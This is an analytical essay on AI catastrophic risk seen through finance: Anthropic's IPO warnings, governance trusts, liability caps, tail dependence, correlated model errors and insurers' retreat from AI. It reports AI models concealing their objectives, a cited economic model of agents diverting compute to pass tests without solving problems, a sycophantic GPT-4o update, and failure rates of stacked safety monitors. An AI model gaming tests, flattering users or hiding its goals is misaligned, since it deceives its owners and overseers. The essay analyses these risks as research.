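Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Its October 26 prospectus warned prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that people inside the company share. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes related warnings. Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including its safety research, and misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their safety harder to measure.

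American companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's warnings take up nearly a third of a 335-page filing, and an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said that long lists are common. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained instead that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down. The existential risk warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it is unusual because a reader who fears the outcome gains nothing by declining to buy the shares.

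### Do market prices restrain the risk?

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models what happens when many small investors take a shared danger as given. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In the model, each company gives its computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. The agent values both the company's profit and its own score on the unauthorized task. The company's owner knows this but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the higher the probability q of a common loss, after which only a fraction ρ of output survives.

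An agent diverts capacity until the last unit is worth as much in either use:

m × (extra profit from useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b), where m = 1 − q + ρq

Here b is the diverted capacity, ψ and b₀ are constants that describe how rewarding diversion is, and m is the share of profits that people can expect to keep after the common loss. Pinter assumes the loss reduces profits but does not affect the agent's score, so m appears only on the left.

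Market prices limit diversion through wages. When agents do less useful work, companies want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable, which draws agents back to it. The common loss encourages diversion. If ψ is 10, b₀ is 5 and the extra profit is 1, an agent diverts 5 units when there is no common risk. If q is 20 percent and half of output would survive, m is 0.9 and the agent diverts 6.1 units. That extra diversion raises q further. Lower wages counteract this increase, but the economy can still settle in either a good state with little diversion or a bad one with a lot.

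Each investor in the model chooses how much AI capacity to install without counting their own effect on q, which is tiny. In Pinter's one-sector economy, everyone can therefore end up with too much capacity, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. This result does not always hold. In an example with two sectors, expanding AI in one sector makes the other sector's product scarce and valuable enough that agents there do more useful work, so total diversion falls.

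To gauge the scale of the effect, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with little diversion and little added risk, though their pessimistic scenarios implied much larger losses. Such estimates are weak evidence about the real economy. The argument about investors is stronger because it assumes only a shared loss and many people who each take it as given. The conclusion that such a loss weakens market discipline also assumes that the loss does not reduce the agent's own reward, which would be false for an agent whose reward depends on its company's survival.

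### Bodies that act for humanity

Some AI companies say they work for a much wider group than shareholders. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a separate body power over the board, and both are public benefit corporations. Delaware requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

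Anthropic's separate body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of stock. The trustees choose their own successors and added Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in October 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

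The Trust differs from the trusts that the prudent investor rule governs. Its designers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), call it a "purpose trust" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, meaning that trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. That purpose is the same three-way balance that the company's directors must strike, so the trustees must also give weight to profit. No member of the public has standing to sue the trustees, as Frances Rowe's nieces had to sue her bank. The trust agreement gives the power to enforce its terms to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held large enough stakes for long enough. A duty to diversify would make no sense either, because the Trust's stock carries votes but no economic rights, and selling it would leave the trustees unable to do their job.

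Shareholders can also overrule the trustees. When the Trust began, a supermajority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and the required share was due to rise over time. Mowshowitz reads the structure adopted for the listing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. In October 2026, shortly before the listing, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was not public, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how firm the trustees' position is.

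OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints every director of the company. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in 2025. On safety and security matters, the company's directors "must solely consider the Mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general can intervene if the committee fails to do its work.

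On paper, OpenAI's safety rule is stricter than Anthropic's because it excludes shareholders' profits from the decision. But the Foundation owned 26 percent of the company after the restructuring, so its wealth depends heavily on OpenAI's success. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners. The committee's chair cannot sit on both boards.

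Neither arrangement gives the public a claim against the company's directors. Under Delaware's statute, as Fried and Reiter explain, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people because of their interest in the public benefit. They also doubt that guardians of this kind do much good on their own. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and most of the board departed. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can do too much as well as too little, and may defeat their own mission. They have only two cases of fully insulated guardians, OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They also argue more generally that if one company holds back for safety, its rivals will take the business.

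### What remains outside humanity's portfolio

If a board treated humanity as its beneficiary and applied the prudent investor rule in good faith, the developer's position would look safer for many harms, because no smaller group is as well diversified. The $50 billion theft is a catastrophe for its victims, but it is about 0.05 percent of the world's yearly output, and gains from AI elsewhere could easily exceed it.

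That arithmetic leaves out who bears the loss. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act requires a trustee with several beneficiaries to treat them impartially, so a trustee could not ruin one beneficiary to enrich another and justify it by the total. A board acting for humanity would need some way to compensate the people harmed before it could treat their loss as offset.

Under the rule, a trustee may count assets outside the trust, such as a widow's pension. Similarly, a ruined family may get help from relatives, and a ruined country may receive foreign aid. But humanity has no outside assets for a trustee to count against a loss that strikes everyone. If the beneficiaries include future generations, extinction would eliminate those beneficiaries too.

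A defender of AI might answer that AI could protect the portfolio, for instance by helping to stop pandemics. If other dangers carry a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe over some period and a new model would cut that to 0.3 percent, releasing it makes humanity safer overall even if the model adds a 0.1 percent risk of its own. The argument is legitimate, and a board that serves humanity ought to consider it. But it depends on estimates of both dangers, not on other holdings making up for the loss afterwards.

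### Regulation and liability instead of a wider duty

Many corporate lawyers would reply that directors should serve their company's shareholders, and that the state should protect outsiders by making the company pay for the harm it does them or by forbidding the conduct. A company that has to pay for that harm will take care in order to protect its own profit. Laster's opinion relies on this division of labour, and Armour and Gordon describe it as the standard view in their field.

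Regulation has an advantage for AI because it binds every developer in a country at once, while a duty at one company leaves its competitors free to carry on. Anthropic's plans reflect this problem. By Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, the company will host outside evaluators on its own, but it will slow the development of more powerful models only if the whole industry does. Regulators also answer to voters, whereas the trustees of a purpose trust answer mainly to one another. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts observe that the company has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society.

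Liability works less well as the harm grows, because a company can pay no more than it is worth. Anthropic's expected valuation before its listing was $1.5 trillion, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. If a release by a company of that size had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $15 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $15 billion, but the company's expected bill would be at most $1.5 billion. Liability would therefore make the company account for at most a tenth of the expected harm. It would account for none of the harm from extinction, since there would be no court and no one left to bring a case.

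Armour and Gordon found two further weaknesses in the case of banks. First, American and English courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses, so most victims of a banking collapse have no claim. This matters less for AI, because a pathogen would cause physical injury, and courts do award damages for that. It could still matter for a cyberattack that shut down payments. Second, managers under pressure to raise the share price may find it cheaper to lobby for looser rules than to make their business safer, so a company run only for its shareholders tends to weaken the regulation that protects everyone else.

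These weaknesses are the best argument for also having a modest duty inside the company. Armour and Gordon offered their liability rule for directors as an addition to bank regulation, to catch risks that regulators miss. For AI, a power to stop a release, like the one OpenAI's safety committee holds, has an advantage over any damages claim because the committee can use it before the harm occurs. Its value depends on whether the committee would use it when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

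## Losses that strike together

A board or regulator deciding whether to release an AI model has to judge whether its worst effects would stay in one part of society or hit many parts at once. Correlation can be a poor guide to this because it describes how two things move together on average. Two investments can move independently in ordinary years and collapse in the same crisis, and a correlation calculated mostly from ordinary years gives little warning of that.

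### What correlation leaves out

Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2002) explained the problem to banks and insurers in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*. They simulated two sets of 1,000 pairs of losses. In both sets, the losses follow the same distribution and the correlation between paired losses is 0.7. But in one set the largest losses coincide far more often than in the other. A risk manager who knew only the correlation and the distribution of each loss could not tell the two sets apart.

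Correlation can be low even when two losses always peak together, because it measures how closely a straight line fits their relationship, and extreme losses often lie far from any such line. In another of their examples, two losses always rise and fall together, yet their correlation is only 0.67. The losses are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and the logarithms have standard deviations of 1 and 2. If the second standard deviation is 4, the correlation drops to about 0.01, although the losses still always peak together. In the earlier common-factor example, the correlation between any two holdings was likewise only 0.1, although a worldwide catastrophe destroyed every holding at once.

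### Tail dependence and copulas

Tail dependence asks about the extremes directly. Take two investments, X and Y, and a small fraction u, such as 1 percent. Given that X is having one of its worst 1 percent of years, how likely is it that Y is too? Lower tail dependence, written λ, is the value this probability approaches as u shrinks towards zero:

λ = limit, as u → 0, of P(Y is in its worst fraction u, given that X is in its worst fraction u)

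As losses become more extreme, the chance that a loss that severe in one investment comes with an equally extreme loss in the other falls toward zero if λ is 0 and approaches certainty if λ is 1.

Statisticians use copulas to study losses that strike together. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes dependence, apart from the typical size of each loss. It replaces every outcome by its rank, so the worst 1 percent of years is treated the same whether the loss is $100 or $100 million. For two outcomes X and Y, the copula C(u, v) is the probability that X is in its worst fraction u and Y is in its worst fraction v. If X and Y are independent, C(u, v) is u × v. Lower tail dependence is the limit of C(u, u)/u as u approaches 0.

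The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the joint normal distribution, and its tail dependence is 0 for any correlation below 1. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.5 and X falls 4 standard deviations below its average. Y is then expected to be only 2 standard deviations below its own average, so it has to fall another 2 to match. If X falls 6, Y has to fall another 3. This gap keeps growing as X falls further, but the spread of Y around its expected value stays the same, so an equally extreme fall in Y becomes less and less likely.

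The Student t copula adds a shock that both investments share. One way to generate it is to draw a pair of outcomes from the bell curve and multiply both by the same random number. When that number is large, both outcomes tend to be extreme. A setting called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how wildly the shared number varies, and a low ν means more variation. With correlation ρ, the tail dependence is

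λ = 2 × T( −√[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)] )

where T is the probability that a variable with a Student t distribution and ν + 1 degrees of freedom falls below the value in the brackets. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the square root is 1.29, T is about 0.127 and λ is about 0.25. Even with a correlation of zero, λ is about 0.08.

Suppose two risks each have a 1 percent chance of a disastrous loss. If they are independent, the chance that both strike is 0.01 percent. With this t copula, multiplying 1 percent by λ gives a chance of about 0.25 percent, 25 times as high. The exact figure is slightly higher, about 0.29 percent, because λ is a limit that applies as the probability of each loss approaches zero.

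| Chance of each loss | Both, if independent | Both, Gaussian copula (correlation 0.5) | Both, t copula (correlation 0.5, ν = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 775 | about 1 in 350 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 18,500 | about 1 in 3,800 |

For losses with a 1 percent chance, assuming independence is a much bigger mistake than choosing the wrong copula. The choice of copula matters more for rarer losses. For losses with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the t copula makes a joint loss almost five times as likely as the Gaussian copula does.

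### The mortgage securities of 2007–08

In the early 2000s, American banks pooled thousands of home loans and divided the pool's income into layers, which they sold as securities. Investors in the bottom layer absorbed the first losses and earned the highest interest. Investors in the top layer lost money only after everyone below them had lost everything, and rating agencies usually gave that layer their best rating, AAA. Because the loans came from many borrowers in many regions, a default in one town was supposed to be largely unrelated to a default in another.

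A small example shows how much depended on that assumption. Suppose a pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and an investor loses money only if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, the investor loses money in about 1 case in 27,000. Suppose instead that house prices have a 5 percent chance of crashing, and that each mortgage has a 24 percent chance of default in a crash and a 4 percent chance otherwise. Each mortgage's overall chance of default is still 5 percent, and the correlation between any two defaults is only 0.04. But nearly every crash brings more than 15 defaults, so the investor now loses money in about 1 case in 20.

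The middle layers of mortgage securities were hard to sell, so banks pooled them into new securities, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and again sold the top layers with AAA ratings. Suppose a CDO holds one layer from each of 100 pools like the one above. Each layer has a 5 percent chance of losses, and the CDO's top investors lose money only if more than 15 layers do. A model that treats the layers as independent again puts the chance of that at about 1 in 27,000. But in a national crash about 98 of the 100 layers would take losses together, so the true chance is about 1 in 20.

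The rating agencies allowed for some dependence between defaults. Standard & Poor's simulated joint defaults in CDOs with a Gaussian copula, a method that the statistician David Li had popularized for credit risk in 2000. But the results depend on the correlation an analyst enters, and there had been no recent nationwide collapse in house prices from which to estimate it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's model for mortgage pools gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in prices. Average US house prices fell by about 27 percent between 2006 and 2012.

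Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage-related securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the Commission. Standard & Poor's had put the chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years at 0.12 percent, but about 28 percent defaulted, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). The economists Cordell, Huang and Williams traced 727 CDOs with an original value of $641 billion and estimated losses of about $420 billion, or 65 percent.

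The first round of pooling did much better than the second. Ospina and Uhlig, in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), found that AAA-rated securities backed directly by home loans had lost only 2.3 percent on average by the end of 2013. Most borrowers kept paying even in the crash, so the top layer of an ordinary pool was protected. The layers inside a CDO tended to fail in the same circumstances, so holding many of them added little protection. Coval, Jurek and Stafford, in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), showed in simulations that modest errors in assumptions about the underlying loans become large errors when a bank repackages layers of those pools into a CDO.

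Loans in Florida and Nevada looked unrelated because the data came from years without a national fall in house prices, the shared cause of their failure. This is a stronger lesson than any about the Gaussian copula, which could have produced alarming forecasts if an analyst had entered a high enough correlation. Lending standards had also fallen, which left many default estimates too low for any copula to correct.

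### What AI systems have in common

AI failures can share a cause more directly than mortgage defaults can, because many people use the same model. Suppose a model has 100 million users and each has a 1 in a million chance of getting dangerous advice on a given day. If the errors are independent, about 100 people get dangerous advice each day, and the number is rarely far from that. If instead there is a 1 in a million chance each day that a faulty update gives every user dangerous advice, the expected number is still 100 a day. But on nearly every day nobody gets dangerous advice, and on about one day in a million all 100 million users do.

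A mild case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had. The new version's replies were too flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Every conversation with it had the same fault, whatever the topic.

Different products can also share suppliers. Businesses increasingly depend on a few very large providers for cloud and AI systems, a concern speakers discussed at a July 2026 conference (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Cambridge Risk Symposium 2026*, 2026). In 2024, a faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million computers. That update did not involve AI, but a faulty update to a widely used AI model could also cause many systems to fail at once.

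Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland cited that outage in *The AI resilience challenge*, their report of November 23, 2026. Its main finding, summarized in the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), is that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses and so fail across whole industries. The researchers distinguish concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many organizations rely on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure, so one breakdown hits them all. Correlation means that separate systems with no common supplier fail in similar ways because they use similar data, designs or decision rules. Correlation is harder to detect, since every system may be running normally. According to Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026), the first sign could be a pattern of complaints, insurance claims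 or lawsuits at unrelated companies.

The researchers sorted AI risks by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. The categories range from limited errors with a clear cause, which existing insurance can in principle cover, to systemic losses whose size and causes nobody can work out in advance. A risk can change category as more companies adopt a system or find ways to recover from its failure. The researchers advise companies to map their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers and to test whether they could keep essential work going without it.

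The evidence behind this framework is expert opinion, gathered in interviews with 50 people between July and September 2026. Of those interviewed, 36 were Zurich executives. Insurers have good reason to think hard about simultaneous claims, but a sample drawn mostly from one company may also reflect that company's view of the problem. The categories are conceptual and come with no probabilities of failure, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026). Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports that the study did not try to measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

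### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured part of what the Zurich team describes. It compared more than 350 language models in pairs, counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. The average pair agreed 60 percent of the time, while models picking a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time. In a second dataset of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random choices.

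Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs. A second good model is therefore a weaker check than its accuracy suggests, because the mistakes accurate models still make tend to be the same ones. This does not mean that better models fail together more often overall, since two models that are each wrong on 2 percent of questions cannot both be wrong on more than 2 percent.

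Some of this agreement may have little to do with AI, because exam writers make certain wrong answers tempting and people choose them too. Random choice is therefore an easy baseline to exceed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers used a stricter baseline, calculated for each pair of models, and still found more identical wrong answers than chance would produce. On that evidence, the number of companies supplying a set of models is a poor guide to how independent the models are.

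Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job description, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all 20 would have been 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3 percent. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. Part of that gap is legitimate, because some applicants were a poor fit and a good judge at any firm would have rejected them. But an applicant whom the models underrated would also have had little chance of an interview at another firm.

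*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether several models together are more reliable than one. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so all 15 failed on about 1 question in 60. Fifteen independent models that were each wrong half the time would all fail on only 1 question in 32,768. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the shared failures, but the models clearly do not fail independently.

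*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors in predicting future events. By the variance formula for a pool of holdings, three forecasts with that correlation are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise that number above 1.3.

Software failures can be partly independent, so running several versions of a program can still help. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages, and several versions of each program then voted on the output. The programs often failed on the same inputs even when their code looked different, and voting gave less than half the improvement that full independence would have. Mixing different models helped more than asking one model several times, while rewording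 the request made almost no difference. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites another experiment in which a vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so partial independence removed about two-thirds of them.

### Estimating what has never happened

These studies measured mistakes on exams, forecasts and programming tasks, not catastrophes. Embrechts and colleagues' warning applies to them too, because the correlation of ordinary errors does not determine how often extreme failures coincide. Models might share many small misconceptions but have unrelated dangerous faults, or they might rarely make the same small mistake but all be vulnerable to one trick that gets past their safety training.

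Skeptics can go further and say that nobody can estimate tail dependence for events that have never occurred. Estimating it is hard even with plenty of data. Suppose an investor has 1,000 past observations of two risks and counts how often both are among their worst ten, or worst 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, the Gaussian copula predicts 1.3 such cases on average, and the t copula predicts 2.9. If the Gaussian copula were correct, three or more cases would still occur about one time in seven, so the investor could hardly tell which copula fits better. For worldwide AI catastrophes, there are no past cases to count. Even 300 releases without a catastrophe would only rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a risk above 1 percent per release. That calculation also assumes that the next model resembles the last 300, which is doubtful when capabilities are growing quickly.

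This objection applies to any precise figure for λ, including the 0.25 in the example above. But it weakens the case for diversification at least as much as the case against it. Anyone who argues that gains elsewhere will offset a loss is assuming that the losses will not coincide, and that assumption also needs evidence. If two risks each have a 1 percent chance of striking, the chance that both strike is 0.01 percent if they are independent and 1 percent if they always coincide. A decision that looks wise only at the low end of that range assumes the losses rarely coincide, and nobody has measured how often they do.

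Analysts can also study the causes of joint failures when they have too few to count. Engineers who assess nuclear plants rarely have data on two safety systems failing together, so they look for what the systems share, such as a power supply, a manufacturer or a maintenance crew. They then assume that some fraction of one system's failures would also disable its backup. For AI models, the shared elements could be training data, a common base model or the tests that developers use to approve a release. Analysts could have used this approach to find the shared cause of mortgage losses by asking what would happen if house prices fell everywhere.

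### When independence helps

Design partly determines tail dependence. Suppose a developer uses a monitor that misses 1 percent of dangerous requests and adds a second with the same miss rate. If the monitors are independent, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. If the second misses a quarter of what the first misses, 1 in 400 gets through, which is 25 times as many as with independent monitors but a quarter as many as with one monitor. A developer could get closer to independence by combining measures that work differently, such as adding a human reviewer or a check at the laboratory that would have to make a pathogen's DNA. Two monitors built on similar models would probably be less independent.

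Independence helps here because harm requires both safeguards to fail, but it increases the risk when one failure is enough. Suppose five developers each release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9 percent. If the models would all fail in the same circumstances, it is only 1 percent. So although a venture capitalist is safer with five independent start-ups than with five copies of one, a variety of developers does not by itself make the world safer. Variety does help if the models guard against one another, or if the others can take over the work of a model that is lost.

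Releasing updates in stages can limit the damage from a shared fault, because fewer people are exposed to it at first. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty 2024 update after 78 minutes, but millions of computers had already crashed. It then promised to release such updates in stages. If the first stage had covered 1 percent of customers, the company would probably have noticed the crashes and stopped the release, because crashes are easy to detect.

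The flattering version of GPT-4o was harder to catch. OpenAI tested it on a small number of users before the full release and said they seemed to like it. People like flattery, so a test that relied on users' reactions made the fault look like an improvement. A small initial release offers even less protection against a fault that appears only once a model has wide access to other systems.

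## Losses too large for any pool

Insurers pool risks, so their willingness to cover a risk is a practical test of whether anyone can pool it. A fire insurer collects premiums from many thousands of households and pays the few whose houses burn down. House fires are mostly unrelated, so the insurer can predict the yearly total fairly well. Pooling breaks down when losses strike together, as the mortgage defaults of 2007–08 did. It can also break down when losses are independent, if a few are large enough.

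### When sharing losses makes them worse

For many kinds of catastrophe, the chance of a loss falls roughly as a power of its size. If the smallest loss is 1, the chance that a loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = x^(−a)

A low value of the tail exponent a means a heavy tail. A loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare when a is 2, but only about six times as rare when a is 0.8.

Suppose n insurers each face one such loss, and they agree to split the total equally, so that each pays the average. An extremely high average nearly always comes from one gigantic loss, which has to exceed nx on its own to push the average above x. Any one loss does this with probability (nx)^(−a), and there are n of them, so

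P(average > x) ≈ n × (nx)^(−a) = n^(1−a) × x^(−a)

An insurer that keeps its own loss pays more than x with probability x^(−a). Sharing losses among n insurers multiplies that probability by n^(1−a). The table shows the effect for 100 insurers and a payment 1,000 times the smallest loss.

| Tail exponent a | Chance for an insurer alone | Chance for each of 100 that share | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
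| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | divides by 100 |
| 1.5 | about 1 in 32,000 | about 1 in 320,000 | divides by 10 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 0.8 | about 1 in 250 | about 1 in 100 | multiplies by 2.5 |

When 100 insurers share their losses equally, each pays only a hundredth of any loss but is exposed to 100 losses instead of one. If the tail index a is below 1, the extra exposure outweighs the smaller shares.

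The expected loss also becomes infinite at a = 1, because losses ten times as large are then ten times as rare. Losses between 10,000 and 100,000 therefore add as much to the expected loss as losses between 1,000 and 10,000, and each larger tenfold band adds the same amount again, without end. The law of large numbers makes an ordinary insurer's costs predictable, but only if the expected loss is finite.

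The formula is an approximation for extreme losses. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a stronger result for Pareto losses, which follow the power law exactly. When a is 1 or less, the average of several such losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any level above the minimum, however modest. The proof for two losses with a = 1 is short. Both losses are at least 1, so if either of them reaches 2x − 1, their average reaches x. The chance that at least one does so is

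2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)²

which is greater than 1/x, the chance for a single loss, whenever x is above 1. At x = 10, the chance is 10 percent for an insurer alone and at least 10.2 percent for one that shares.

The theorem requires losses that have the same distribution and are either independent or tend to offset one another. It never holds when the expected loss is finite, except in the trivial case where all the losses are always equal. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later work that extends it to Pareto losses of different kinds. The conclusion reverses for gains, so an investor in research projects with equally heavy-tailed payoffs should own a small share of many, because one enormous success can pay for all the failures.

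*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of the power-law exponent a from other studies. The estimates are 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. Pandemic deaths also fit a power law with an exponent below 1. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on the few largest losses on record. In a study of banks' losses from fraud, errors and similar failures, six of eight business lines had exponents below 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two.

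### Capped losses and the nondiversification trap

Real losses are finite because there is only so much wealth to lose. This cap makes the expected loss finite, which restores the benefits of pooling, but only for pools that are large compared with the cap. Suppose each insurer has $1 billion of capital and faces one loss a year of between $1 million and $100 billion, with a = 0.8. An insurer fails if its share of the losses exceeds its capital.

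| Insurers in the pool | Chance that each fails in a given year |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 250 |
| 10 | about 1 in 155 |
| 50 | about 1 in 110 |
| 200 | about 1 in 4,400 |

In the pools of 10 and 50, one huge loss can bankrupt every member. The pool of 200 has $200 billion in combined capital, so bankrupting it normally takes two huge losses in the same year.

An insurer that joins nine others therefore raises its own risk, and joining becomes worthwhile only if more than 100 do it together. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (2009), showed how a market can get stuck this way. In their model, companies may refuse to insure catastrophes, or to share them through reinsurance (insurance for insurers), even though the market has enough capital to spread the risk fully. The trap can arise when losses have heavy tails and insurers have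 limited liability. An insurer's owners can lose no more than their capital, so if they keep the risk to themselves, a gigantic loss costs them the same as one that just wipes out that capital. The paper suggests that a central agency might help insurers act together.

The cap also affects the price of cover. In the example, the expected loss is about $46 million a year with a cap of $100 billion and about $195 million with a cap of $100 trillion. The fair premium would differ more than fourfold because of a cap that nobody has observed. The economist Martin Weitzman raised a related difficulty about climate change.

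### Cover for nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics

In the 1950s, private insurers would not offer American nuclear plants enough coverage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the industry's liability and arranges payment in two layers. The operator of the damaged plant first draws on $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, a limit last adjusted for inflation in 2023. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion.

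Suppose an accident causes $3 billion of damage. The private insurers pay the first $500 million, and the operators owe the rest, about $26 million per reactor. The rules limit what they owe in any one year to about $25 million per reactor, so they could spread this over two years. If they owed the maximum, the payments would take more than six years.

The operators owe nothing beyond these layers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the federal government as backing both layers. For commercial reactors, the Act commits Congress to decide what further compensation the public needs but sets aside no money for it. Japan's government estimated in 2023 that the Fukushima accident would cost about ¥23 trillion, or roughly $160 billion. That is about ten times the American pool, though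 it includes the cost of dismantling the plant, which liability cover would not pay for. Price-Anderson made nuclear power insurable partly by leaving the largest losses to the public.

The second layer also depends on the other operators still being able to pay. After Fukushima, Japan's remaining reactors shut down one by one, and by May 2012 none was running. If an American accident had the same result, the operators would be billed just as they stopped earning money.

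Insurers withdrew terrorism cover in Britain after the Provisional IRA bombed the City of London, and in 1993 the government helped set up Pool Re, a reinsurance pool with state backing. In the United States, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Under the terms renewed in 2019, an insurer first pays claims up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. The government then pays 80 percent of the remainder until the year's total reaches $100 billion, and neither owes anything above that.

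The United States has no comparable programme for pandemics. Many commercial property policies have excluded losses from viruses since 2006, and when Covid-19 closed businesses in 2020, American courts mostly sided with the insurers. No pool of premiums could have covered the losses, because the closures hit most of the policyholders paying into it. The government instead lent about $800 billion through the Paycheck Protection Program, nearly as much as the capital of all American property and casualty insurers, and forgave most of the loans.

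### Insurers' retreat from AI

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, and courts and brokers generally assumed that they covered it. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an allegation alone. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so.

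AI developers have little insurance cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for new AI risks, and specialist insurers offer other businesses at most $25 million to $50 million each. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, explained that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

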